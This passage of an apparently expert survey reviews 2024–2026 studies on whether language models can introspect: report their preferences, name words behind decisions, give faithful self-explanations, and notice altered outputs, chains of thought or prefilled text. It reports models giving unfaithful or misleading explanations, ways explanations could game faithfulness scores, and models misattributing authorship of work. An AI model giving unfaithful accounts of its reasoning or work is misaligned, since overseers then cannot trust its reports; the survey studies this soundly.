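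They found that a model's stated preferences matched its own direct preferences no better than the similarity between models predicted. In the grammar experiment, the correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. The word-choice experiment gave the same result for Wikipedia text, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The nonsense and the random strings are the fairest tests because they have no right answer that all models might know.

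This is the most relevant evidence on whether models can report their own word preferences, and it suggests they can't. But the nearly identical versions were all OLMo 2 models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and the largest model in the study was Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models might do better. The study also tested only which word a model prefers, not how much the choice matters.

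In 2024, Binder and colleagues got a positive result by training models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second character. Each model did this better than another model trained on the same facts about it. Song and colleagues object that the comparison didn't control for how similar the models were. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) notes that the model may simply have simulated its answer and described the result. That would be useful, but it doesn't require the model to represent its own internal states.

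Singh and colleagues also re-examined two newer kinds of test. In one, researchers give a model sentences with labels computed from its own activations, then ask it to label new ones. Llama 3.1 8B did well, but so did simple classifiers that used only the words' initial representations. When the researchers made the labels arbitrary, so that they no longer followed the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always guessing the most common label.

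The other test comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey added a pattern to the activations of Claude models, such as one associated with writing in capitals, and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. In some trials, the models named the idea behind the pattern. Singh and colleagues couldn't test those models, but they gave four open models a further condition in which only the prompt pushed them towards an idea. The models still often reported that someone had altered their activations. Their answers apparently depended on whether something was unusual, not on its source. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

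### A model's account of writing a poem

Asking a model how it wrote something is the closest anyone has come to asking it to explain its own word choices. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model wrote six lines in rhyming couplets and described six stages, including jotting down phrases such as "gentle giants", picturing a family on the savanna, choosing the rhyme scheme, and reading the poem aloud several times.

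Gemini couldn't have read anything aloud, and this version didn't write a chain of thought in which to collect phrases or revise lines. Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective only if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and that state or mechanism helped cause the report. They conclude that Gemini's account was most likely an imitation of how people describe writing, but allow that parts of it could loosely match real processes. For example, the rhymes in the first lines did influence the later lines, because the model read them as it continued.

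Any reader of the poem can see the accurate parts of the account, such as that it rhymes in couplets and mentions trumpeting. The account has no information about the word choices themselves, such as which other words had been likely and which of them would have forced a different next line. For instance, it leaves out that "Slow they stand" has to rhyme with "grand". Comșa and Shanahan wanted to clarify a concept with a few examples, so they didn't compare the account with the model's probabilities.

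Comșa and Shanahan are more positive about a second case, which they accept as a minimal form of introspection. Gemini 1.0 Pro estimated whether its temperature was high or low. The model has no direct access to the setting, but it can read its own output, which the setting affects. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a later test that undermines this example. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model usually reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was. It was judging the style of the text, as any reader could. A model that explains its own wording by rereading it would have the same limitation, because a finished text doesn't show the alternatives it could have contained.

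### Why a report can miss what the activations contain

When a probe finds information that a model's answers lack, the information may never reach the part of the network that produces the answer, or it may be available but the question may be about something else. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) provide a clear example of the first case in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They trained Qwen3 models to choose products for 100 invented characters, each of whom gave hidden weights to five attributes. A character called Gregor Samsa, for example, might care about a washing machine's noise and price. The training data included only the choices. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model to state the weights and compared its answers with the weights implied by its choices.

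Early in training, the 32-billion-parameter model's choices already correlated with the hidden weights at 0.82, but its stated weights correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The question was the same both times, and the model was never trained to answer it, so a badly worded question can't explain the early failure.

The difference was where the model stored the preferences. Atkinson and colleagues removed the effects of training one layer after another and found that the later version relied on layers five or six places earlier in the network. They suggest that a model can put information into words only if the information is available before the layers that do this. A second experiment supports this. A 14-billion-parameter model couldn't report its preferences accurately after normal training, but did much better when the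 researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. However, these preferences came from long training, whereas the reasons for choosing one word in one sentence exist only briefly and may not follow the same pattern.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the gap between what a model registers and what it reports depends on the set-up. The researchers gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a large artificial signal to its activations at one of them, and asked it which sentence had been altered. Early in training, a probe found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model answered at chance, 11.1%. By the end of training, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. But when the researchers added the signal a few layers later, the fully trained model was right only 37.7% of the time. A low score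 in one set-up therefore doesn't prove that a model is generally unable to report what it registers.

In the same experiment, a probe on an untrained network with random weights found the right sentence 37.2% of the time. Nikankin and colleagues' probes also did better than chance on random networks, though not as well as on trained ones. A probe can therefore succeed partly because activations preserve traces of the input, even if the model has learned nothing about their significance.

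A poorly matched question plausibly explains much of the gap in the summary study and part of Gemini's low score. It explains less of Du and colleagues' result, because they asked the judges to rate the same quantity they had measured. Their result is therefore the best evidence that a model can fail to recognise what mattered in its own reasoning, although the model that wrote the reasoning was very small and the study measured whole reasoning steps.

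For single words, researchers would need a question whose answer they can check against the model's behaviour. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes such a task, in which a model has to predict the first, second or third word of its answer to a question, and only an exact match counts. In a similar test of importance, researchers would ask a model which word in its finished answer would most change the rest if replaced, then check by replacing words and resampling. The model's answers would be evidence of special access only if they were more accurate than those of another model of similar ability that had read the same text.

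## How well models name the words behind their own decisions

Most of the evidence on whether models can name important words comes from classifying other people's text, because testing a model's claims there takes much less computation. Each check takes only one more classification, whereas finding the word that mattered most in a model's own answer requires replacing words and resampling the rest many times. Researchers ask a model for a label, ask which words were responsible, and then change those words to see whether the label changes too. They want to know whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what actually drove the model's answer, because even an entirely convincing explanation can be unfaithful.

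### Listing, hiding and editing

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, designed tests for three kinds of explanation. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, illustrate all three with the sentence "I hate waking up early", which a model classifies as negative.

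In an attribution explanation, the model lists the words that decided its label, such as "hate" in "I hate waking up early". To test the explanation, researchers replace each listed word with a marker and have the model classify the new text, "I REDACTED waking up early". Madsen and colleagues allow the answer "unknown" and count the explanation as faithful if the model can no longer classify the text, while Doi and colleagues only require the label to change.

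In a redaction explanation, the model itself hides the words and returns the whole sentence. The resulting text and the test are the same, but the model also has to copy everything else correctly.

In a counterfactual explanation, the model edits a sentence so that it would get the opposite label. For example, a model that classified "I hate waking up early" as negative might change "hate" to "love". The edit is valid if the model then classifies the new sentence as positive, and minimal if no smaller edit would have worked. Whether an edit is minimal depends on the measure of distance. Changing "hate" to "love" is minimal by the number of words changed, since any edit must change at least one. But if "like" would also have flipped the label, "love" changed the meaning more than necessary.

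The second classification must happen in a new conversation. Otherwise the request for a positive version is still in the model's context, and the model may classify the result as positive for that reason alone.

Even in this simple example, hiding words can make a good answer like "hate" fail the test. Without "hate", the sentence still mentions waking up early, which people complain about more often than they praise, so a sensible model might guess "negative" again.

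Madsen and colleagues tried the tests on five models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, and no form of explanation was reliable in every case. On film reviews, counterfactuals worked best for Llama 2, attribution for Mistral and redaction for Falcon 40B. Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use the tests.

### Passing a test without explaining anything

A model could pass the first two tests by listing or hiding every word, since it can't classify an empty text. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this for redaction, though they didn't see it happen. A model could also pass the third test by replacing the whole sentence with a new, positive one. Doi and colleagues prevent the easiest of these shortcuts by comparing only explanations that name or change the same number of words. They also reject edits that insert the label itself, such as "positive".

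*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) formally defines when a score is open to gaming. It uses a related test, in which researchers insert a word into a text. I is 1 if the word changes the model's answer and 0 if not, and E is 1 if the model's explanation mentions the word and 0 if not. A score is open to gaming if a model can do well on it while E and I are statistically independent, because its explanations then carry no information about which words affected its answers.

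The original version of this test measured the share of influential words that the explanations mentioned, so a model could score 100% by repeating its whole input. Siegel and colleagues instead use the correlation between E and I across all the inserted words, so a model scores well only if it mentions influential words more often than others.

However, the correlation also depends on what share of the inserted words have an effect. Suppose a model mentions 80% of the influential words and 20% of the rest. If half of the words are influential, the correlation is 0.60. If only 1.4% are, which is the share of insertions that changed Qwen 2.5 72B's answers on one dataset, the correlation is about 0.17. Siegel and colleagues therefore propose another score that doesn't depend on this share. They ask for explanations of several lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive, and measure how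 well the model balances mentioning influential words against leaving out irrelevant ones.

In one example, an unlikely word changed the model's answer. The text describes an older man sweeping the ground while another person enters a building, and the model must decide whether it follows that the man is outdoors. Qwen 2.5 72B gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. After the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", it gave "entailment" 93.8%. Its explanation mentioned the sweeping but not "greyish". A reader would accept that explanation, because hardly anyone would suspect that the building's colour mattered.

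Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models and found that the larger models within each family gave more faithful explanations. But the tasks were ordinary common-sense questions, where a convincing explanation and an honest one rarely conflict. The results may not apply to decisions that a model has a reason to hide.

### Finding the smallest change that flips a decision

Researchers usually can't prove that an edit to a text was minimal, because the number of possible edits is practically endless. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using short descriptions built from a few facts. Models had to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 from their age and education, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million from its size and numbers of rooms and floors, or whether a patient had heart disease from four medical and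 personal details. Each task had between 1,600 and 1,936 possible descriptions. The researchers collected each model's answer to every one, so for any description they could look up the nearest one with the opposite answer.

They measured the distance between two descriptions z and z′ as the average change in their p features, each divided by that feature's range:

d(z, z′) = (1/p) Σ |zₖ − z′ₖ| / rangeₖ

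Each house had four features, one of which was its number of bedrooms, from one to five. Adding a bedroom covers a quarter of the range of one of the four features, so it moves a house by ¼ × ¼, or 1/16 of the greatest possible distance. The excess distance is how much further an edit moved the house than the smallest edit that would have flipped the answer.

The researchers tested seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. In one condition, they asked only for a version that would get the opposite answer. In the other, they asked for the smallest change that would do so and explained how they measured distance. The table gives the average validity across the seven models and the average excess distance of o3's valid edits.

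| Task | Valid edits, any size | Valid edits, smallest requested | o3's excess, any size | o3's excess, smallest requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97.1% | 36.3% | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| House prices | 95.6% | 19.6% | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Heart disease | 97.9% | 27.1% | 0.50 | 0.02 |

When edits could be any size, the models succeeded by making larger changes than necessary. When o3 had to raise a house's price above $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house available, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Such an edit is valid, but it gives almost no information about where the model's threshold lies. When the models had to make the smallest change that would work, their edits were usually too small. They found an exactly minimal edit in 14.9% of cases on average, and no model did so in more than 32% of cases on any task.

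The second condition is strict because the prompt told models to land just across the boundary. A model with a good but slightly imprecise estimate of its threshold would fail about half the time. Average validity was only 20% to 36%, which suggests that the models systematically underestimated the change they needed. The excess distance covers only valid edits, so it doesn't show how narrowly the others missed.

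Mayne and colleagues found that unstable answers didn't explain the failed edits, at least for Llama 3.3 70B, since 91.4% of its failed edits on the income task also failed under all 50 reworded versions of the question. Arithmetic wasn't the whole cause either, because the reasoning models almost always picked the nearest of four houses correctly, while the other models did so 58% to 72% of the time.

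The remaining possible explanation was that models don't try to predict their own behaviour. None of 30 randomly chosen chains of thought from the larger DeepSeek model explicitly addressed how the model itself would answer the edited question. They often described the decision boundary as if it belonged to some other system. This is a small sample from one model, and a chain of thought may leave things out. When the researchers told the same model to predict its own answer for at least five candidate edits, validity on house prices rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Its predictions were often wrong, so getting a model to try self-prediction isn't enough.

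### Counterfactual edits to real text

The edits in that study changed ages and floor areas rather than freely chosen words. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary text. Ten Llama and Qwen models edited film reviews to flip their sentiment and short texts to change whether a statement followed from them.

Larger models were much better at making edits that flipped their own labels. On film reviews, edits by the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, flipped its label 3% of the time, compared with 82% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Among the Qwen models, the rate rose with size from 17% to 94%. Larger models also made more of their edits in passages that people had marked as evidence for the label.

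These models were also supposed to change as little as possible, yet the larger ones succeeded far more often than the models in the 2025 study. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" takes a review well past neutral, while a model can raise a patient's blood pressure by slightly too little to change the decision. Kalyvas and colleagues also had no way of finding the smallest edit that would have worked, so they measured only how close each edit stayed to the original. On film reviews, the largest Qwen model's average edit distance was about 22% of the length of the text, so smaller edits may well have been possible.

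A high flip rate doesn't require self-knowledge, either, because a competent writer can turn a negative review into one that nearly any classifier would call positive. A model's edits would show self-knowledge only if they flipped its own label more reliably than another model's edits did.

Kalyvas and colleagues also had models list the decisive words first and then change only words from that list. They conclude that this makes explanations look better to people but less faithful. The results support the first claim, since these edits were the closest to the original and best matched the human evidence in 15 of 20 settings. Support for the second is mixed. Compared with the ordinary prompt, listing words first raised the flip rate in 11 settings and lowered it in nine. It lowered the rate for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks. Restricting edits to the listed words made these models'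 decisions harder to change, so the lists probably left out something that mattered.

### Explanations that help predict a model

An explanation can be useful without locating the exact threshold. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions about patients, employees, bank customers and moral dilemmas. Five other models then predicted the answer to a similar question, which in most of the datasets differed in at most two details. They did this once without the first model's explanation and once with it. If A₀ is their accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, then

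normalised gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The gain is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation provides, so raising accuracy from 70% to 80% is a gain of one third. Gains across models ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so every model's explanations helped. Explanations helped most with diabetes cases, where the average gain was 42.8%, and least with moral dilemmas, where it was 6.0%.

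Some explanations were badly misleading. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Depending on the model, between about 6% and 15% of explanations left all five observers with the wrong prediction.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced gains 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher. The researchers take this as evidence of privileged access, a model's special knowledge of itself, which Song and colleagues failed to find. But the substitutes produced about nine tenths of the gain. The comparison also didn't control for how similar the models were, which was Song and colleagues'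 objection to an earlier experiment.

The results of the 2025 and 2026 studies are compatible. A model that names age and cholesterol as its reasons helps an observer guess which way a change in either will push its answer, even if the model can't predict how large a change it would take to alter that answer. Likewise, a model might correctly name "hate" as the decisive word without being able to predict whether "dislike" would have led to the same decision.

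### Training models to name the right words

Doi and colleagues tried to improve explanations by training on words that had measurably affected the model. They hid each word w of a text x in turn and recorded how much the probability of the model's label fell:

influence(w) = P(label | x) − P(label | x with w hidden)

Two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, were then trained to name, hide or replace the word that most influenced their decision. Faithfulness improved in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and type of explanation. On social media posts, the larger model's one-word lists passed the faithfulness test 25.5% of the time, up from 14.0%, and its one-word edits passed 59.5% of the time, up from 30.3%. Training on one kind of explanation often helped with the others. A model trained only to list words also became better at replacing them, which memorising a format would not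 easily explain. Its successful lists included "not", "no" and "don't" as well as "hate" and "love", so it hadn't just learned to pick emotional words.

The test makes a high score impossible, so 25.5% is better than it looks. Hiding the most influential word changed the larger model's label in only 30.4% of the training examples that the researchers checked. With two possible labels, if hiding that word doesn't change the label, hiding any other single word shouldn't either. So for roughly 70% of the posts, no one-word list could have passed.

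In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tested whether models know that a word mattered, separately from whether they mention it. They inserted a word into a question, such as "secretly" in "Jordan secretly stayed late at the office", and asked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B whether it had changed their answer. Before training, the correlation between the models' reports and whether the answer had actually changed was −0.01 for Llama and 0.11 for Qwen. After training on correct yes-or-no answers, it was 0.54 and 0.55. If the cases were balanced and the errors evenly divided, that would mean the models were right about 77% of the time.

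But when these trained models explained their decisions in their own words, they usually did not mention the influential word. A different method rewarded explanations for mentioning a word only if that word had changed the answer. This raised the correlation between influence and mention to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. Part of that gain may be an artefact, because the labels for which words changed the answer came from the models before training, and their decisions could have changed since.

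It isn't clear that either method taught the models about themselves. Their skill at detecting influential inserted words didn't transfer to new datasets. One would expect this failure if the models had learned which insertions tend to change answers in a familiar kind of question, and another model trained on the same labels might have learned that too.

### Do the tests suit language models?

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that the usual tests of faithfulness don't suit models' explanations of themselves. A model can give different answers to the same input, and a trivial change such as a missing comma can affect its answer. It may also repeat its answer after researchers hide every relevant word, because it falls back on general knowledge.

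Randomness in the models' answers explains a modest part of their shortfall. In their 2026 study, Mayne and colleagues sampled two models repeatedly and calculated the gain for a perfect observer who always knew each model's most likely answer. This observer's gain would have been 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, while the actual gains were about 35%. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from 100% and a seventh of Gemma's.

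Models' sensitivity to trivial changes is a stronger objection to the tests that hide words. If hiding any two words changes a model's answer 10% of the time, some explanations will pass by luck. Researchers can correct for this by also hiding an equal number of words the model didn't name, much as other studies compare an edit with a harmless paraphrase of equal size. The tests by Madsen and colleagues don't include this control.

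The most damaging point is that a model's answer can stay the same when words are hidden, and general knowledge isn't the only reason this happens. Kalyvas and colleagues use the sample review "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." With "dull" hidden, the review is still plainly negative because two other criticisms remain. Results from Doi and colleagues suggest that such redundancy is common. If hiding one or two words changes the answer, that is therefore fairly good evidence for an explanation that named them, but an unchanged answer is only weak evidence against it.

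The objection doesn't apply to every test. A counterfactual edit has to remove or outweigh all the evidence for the old label, so redundancy doesn't excuse a failed edit. Predicting answers to similar questions doesn't involve hiding words, and most of the questions in the 2026 study came from real records. Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to pay more attention to whether explanations help people make decisions. But they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so researchers still need a way to test for faithfulness.

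A practical approach is to treat a model's explanation as a useful guess that needs checking. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, had three models decide whether two records, such as those for a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750, describe the same thing. The models also scored each word's importance and proposed edits that would reverse the decision. The scores only weakly reflected what drove the decisions, and often didn't fit the evidence from edits. Outside methods, which change words systematically and check how the answer changes, did better but needed far more calls to the model. A combined method that started its search from the words the model had named did about as well as the outside methods, and in the best case needed about a tenth as many calls.

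### Words in the input and words in the output

All of these experiments were about words in the input. The models produced labels, lists, explanations and edited copies, but nobody asked which words in that output had mattered. Mayne and colleagues say that extending their measure from classification to free text is an open problem.

Knowing which of its own words matter is probably harder for a model than knowing which input words decided a label. General knowledge helps with an input, since anyone who speaks English would guess that "hate" decides the sentiment of a sentence. It wouldn't reveal that the comma after "There are 4 friends" led a model to leave the host out when dividing the cookies. A model explaining a label also has the whole input available, but its finished text doesn't include the words it nearly wrote. And to predict the effect of changing an input word, a model only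 has to predict the label, while changing an output word can alter all the text after it.

The two skills overlap, because each word a model writes becomes part of its input. A model that could name the words behind a label might also be able to name the lines of its reasoning that its final answer depends on. But it could still fail to name the words that set the direction of that reasoning, such as those where it decided to convert 66666 to decimal.

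## Whether models notice that their own words were changed

Researchers can change some of a model's words and watch how it reacts, instead of asking it which words matter. A model that knows which words carry meaning should react when someone changes "may approve" to "will approve", but could reasonably ignore a change from "large grant" to "big grant". It might notice that the text now contains something wrong or out of place, which any careful reader could spot. It might also notice that it didn't write the word itself, which requires some trace of what it had been about to write. Most of these experiments are meant to test the second ability, but many of the reactions they record require only the first.

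### An odd word in place of "the"

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) altered models' answers while the models were still writing them. The models answered 100 simple questions, such as what the capital of Australia is. Whenever a model wrote "the", the software replaced it with an unrelated word or phrase, and the model continued from the altered text. Cetoli ran every question with each of 100 words for everyday objects, such as "scarf" and "canoe", and with the phrase "Mandela effect", a well-known kind of false memory. There were 191,900 trials across 19 open models with roughly 2 to 72 billion parameters.

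Three language models then judged the replies by majority vote. Depending on the model tested, 1% to 46% of replies remarked that a word was out of place, 12% to 48% still gave the correct answer, and 62% to 97% became incoherent or repetitive or fixated on the odd word. Fewer than 0.1% said that a word had been substituted, and at least one of those said the substitution was in the user's question.

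When models did comment, they usually gave an innocent explanation. Gemma 3 27B noticed "scarf" in its answer and wrote, "I was trying to be playful". Qwen2.5-72B apologised for writing "rowboat", and a smaller Qwen model treated "doormat" as the user's typo.

Cetoli also measured the surprisal of the eight tokens after each replacement. In all 19 models it was higher than the average in an unaltered answer to the same question, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats (the unit for surprisal in natural logarithms). The models always wrote the most likely token, so a rise means that their top choice had a lower probability. A rise of 0.54 nats cuts a typical token's probability by about 42%. But the models with the largest rises weren't the ones that commented most often on the odd word. gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise and commented in 13% of replies, while Qwen2.5-14B had a rise of only 0.18 nats and commented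 in 46%.

Cetoli concludes that every model registers the change internally, even if it doesn't mention it. That is true only in a weak sense, because language models become less certain after an unexpected word in any text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this by adding one token to a fixed text. If the token's surprisal is S, and the entropy of the model's next prediction is H before the addition and H′ after it, then approximately

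(H′ − H)/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

Entropy is average surprisal, so S − H is how much more surprising the token was than expected. A chat model starting a reply and a model without chat training reading web pages differed in β, the change after a token exactly as surprising as expected, but had about the same sensitivity, a. The extra uncertainty after "scarf" is therefore no evidence that a model recognises interference with its own writing.

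The low rate of replies that mentioned a substitution may also understate how often the models noticed one. Nobody asked them what had happened, and a typo is a more ordinary explanation for a strange word than tampering. The software also kept changing their comments, so one model's attempt to describe the problem came out as "Lantern is replaced with lantern".

The experiment replaced only the word "the", always with something that made no sense there, so it can't show whether models distinguish harmful substitutions from harmless ones. It also included no frontier models. All 19 models ran on a single graphics card, some in compressed form, and those able to reason before answering may not have done so under the standard settings.

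### Altered reasoning

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, made changes closer to ordinary text. They tested four large open models, GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, on difficult exam questions and competition maths. They altered half of the chains of thought, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In early trials without a warning, the models did no better than guessing. The prompt in the main experiments therefore told the models that someone might have modified their reasoning.

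Even then, accuracy was generally only slightly above 50%, and the difference was often not statistically significant. On the exam questions, most results were no better than chance even when the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning.

The models were not clearly better at detecting changes to their own text. On one set of exam questions, they detected changes to another model's reasoning about as well as changes to their own, and none of the differences was significant. Any ability they had apparently came from noticing abnormal text, as a reader might, rather than from remembering the original. This fits the earlier finding that a probe on one model's activations could predict which steps mattered to another model.

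The researchers also changed one step in every chain of thought, told the models what kind of change it was, and asked where it was. The models found an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases. When a step was paraphrased or deleted, their accuracy was in the low single digits. A chain of thought can have dozens of steps, so that low accuracy may be close to guessing.

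An inserted sentence was also much harder to detect if it was about the problem but didn't follow from the reasoning. In a yes-or-no test with half-finished reasoning, accuracy fell well below 50%. Models that simply couldn't tell should score near 50% by guessing, so something else probably lowered accuracy, such as replies without a usable answer.

In one of the rare cases where a model noticed a paraphrase, Kimi was checking the options of a multiple-choice question. Its notes on the other options used "This means", but the reworded note began "Option D suggests". Kimi pointed out the break in the pattern and the more formal wording. The two versions meant the same thing, so style was the only clue.

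A model may be able to detect a change that it doesn't mention. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), which tested actual errors, found that models often leave errors uncorrected in their own output but correct the same errors when a user presents them. Its measure of this gap averaged 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89.3%, so the models could usually find the mistake once prompted to look. Napa and colleagues asked about changes in both conditions, which may be why they found no such gap. The reasoning models in von Recum and colleagues' experiments usually corrected false steps without help, but they could have done so without noticing that someone else had made the mistake.

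### Text put in a model's mouth

Some companies let users write the start of a model's reply or one of its earlier turns, which is called prefilling. Safety researchers use prefills to see, for example, how a model continues after it has apparently begun to do something harmful. The results are harder to interpret if the model recognises that it didn't write the text.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with harmless questions of taste, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games. For each of eight models, they kept only the questions it answered consistently across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the option the model had not chosen, either as the model's reasoning, as the start of its answer, or as an earlier turn. Afterwards they asked the model whether all of the text was its own.

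Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged unaltered text. When it could reason before answering, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on altered and unaltered text) reached 96% on inserted reasoning. But in 97% of its explanations for detecting inserted reasoning, Opus cited an unusual structure, mainly a visible marker around the reasoning that it seldom writes for casual questions. The 96% therefore probably reflects the unusual format more than unfamiliar words. For inserted openings, Opus cited style in 77% of its explanations and content it wouldn't have written, such as claims to have tasted food, in 57%. These explanations may not be faithful, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how Opus detected the insertions.

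In one part of the study, other models rephrased the inserted text but kept its position and arguments, to separate the effect of wording from that of content. Rephrasing multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Haiku 4.5, but left them unchanged for Gemini 3 Flash. For the Claude models, rephrasing affected detection more than whether the text argued for or against their usual choice.

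All eight models were much more likely to abandon the inserted position in what they wrote next if it conflicted with their usual answer, while the rephrasing had little consistent effect. This is partly built into the test, since a model has no reason to abandon a position it already holds. How a model responded to the content often didn't match its judgment about who wrote it. In 28% of trials with an inserted opening, Opus said it hadn't written the text, though it had continued in the same direction. In 28% of trials with an inserted earlier turn, it returned to its usual answer but accepted the turn as its own.

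Models rarely mentioned unprompted that their words had been changed. When Wang and colleagues replaced an assistant turn in conversations and had 14 models continue them, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. Results from longer tasks are hard to interpret. On software problems, GPT-5.2 was more likely to claim successful work as its own. Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything, including most of its own successful work, so its high rate of disowning foreign text is little evidence that it can tell that text from its own.

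### Comparing a word with an earlier intention

A model could recognise that a word isn't its own by comparing it with what it had been about to write. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tests this with concept injection, which adds a pattern to a model's activations. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but replaced their reply with a random word such as "bread". When he asked whether they had meant to say it, the models typically answered that the word was an accident.

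Lindsey then injected the concept of bread while the model was reading the sentence, before it reached the planted word. Claude Opus 4.1 disowned "bread" less often and sometimes made up a reason for having chosen it. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting the concept of bread after the planted word, didn't have the same effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its activations from before the word appeared.

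G. and Lindsey studied a similar comparison in Llama-3.1-70B. Given a request such as "Think of a food", the model had usually chosen a topic before its first word. G. and Lindsey could disrupt this plan by starting its reply with "Haggis is". They asked the model to finish the answer and then judge whether someone else had written the beginning. For five topics where it reliably detected such openings, it gave the answer "prefilled" a probability of 56% to 99%.

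They then replaced the information that the model had stored while reading the request with what it would have stored for "Describe haggis". The probability fell below 1% for four topics and to 16% for the fifth. A similar replacement also had the opposite effect, making the model disown answers that it had written freely, on all eight topics tested. The replacement worked even after the answer was complete, so the model apparently makes the comparison when it has to give a verdict, not while it is writing.

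This comparison doesn't seem to rely on surprise. When G. and Lindsey applied only the part of the replacement along the directions they had linked to surprise and entropy, the verdict stayed the same, while the remaining part had the full effect. Separate mechanisms could also explain why surprisal and remarks matched so poorly in Cetoli's experiment, though G. and Lindsey tested only one model's verdicts.

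However, the stored information includes the request as well as any plan. After the replacement, the model had in effect read "Describe haggis", so it could have accepted "Haggis is" because it suited the request. Lindsey's experiment is less open to this objection because the sentence stayed the same, but the injection might have made bread seem like a natural association. Researchers disagree about a similar question in people. *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring* (Lind, Hall and colleagues, 2014) contrasts theories in which speakers compare what they hear themselves say with what they intended, and theories in which they partly infer what they meant from what they hear.

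Models also show a mixture of detection and confusion when a concept is injected without a planted word. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time, with no false alarms in 100 control trials. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the test on open Qwen and Llama models with 821 concepts, and the models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a signal that something had changed appeared in the middle layers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model but weakened before the output, so the model's answers understated the signal in its activations. The models that Singh and colleagues tested couldn't reliably tell an injection from a manipulated prompt, even when the possible answers included both.

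### Explaining a choice one didn't make

People also overlook changes to their own choices and then justify the altered choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI responses and then explain why. In 200 cases, the page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One had chosen a response explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the other response, which described Lucifer as a planet. These swaps changed far more than a synonym, so missing a change doesn't prove that it was unimportant.

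Wu also told 15 language models that they had chosen the opposite response. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, but they could still read their original choice and reasons. When the first reply contained only the choice, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. The increase was significant in only four of the 15 models, which apparently relied on their earlier reasons to notice the false claim.

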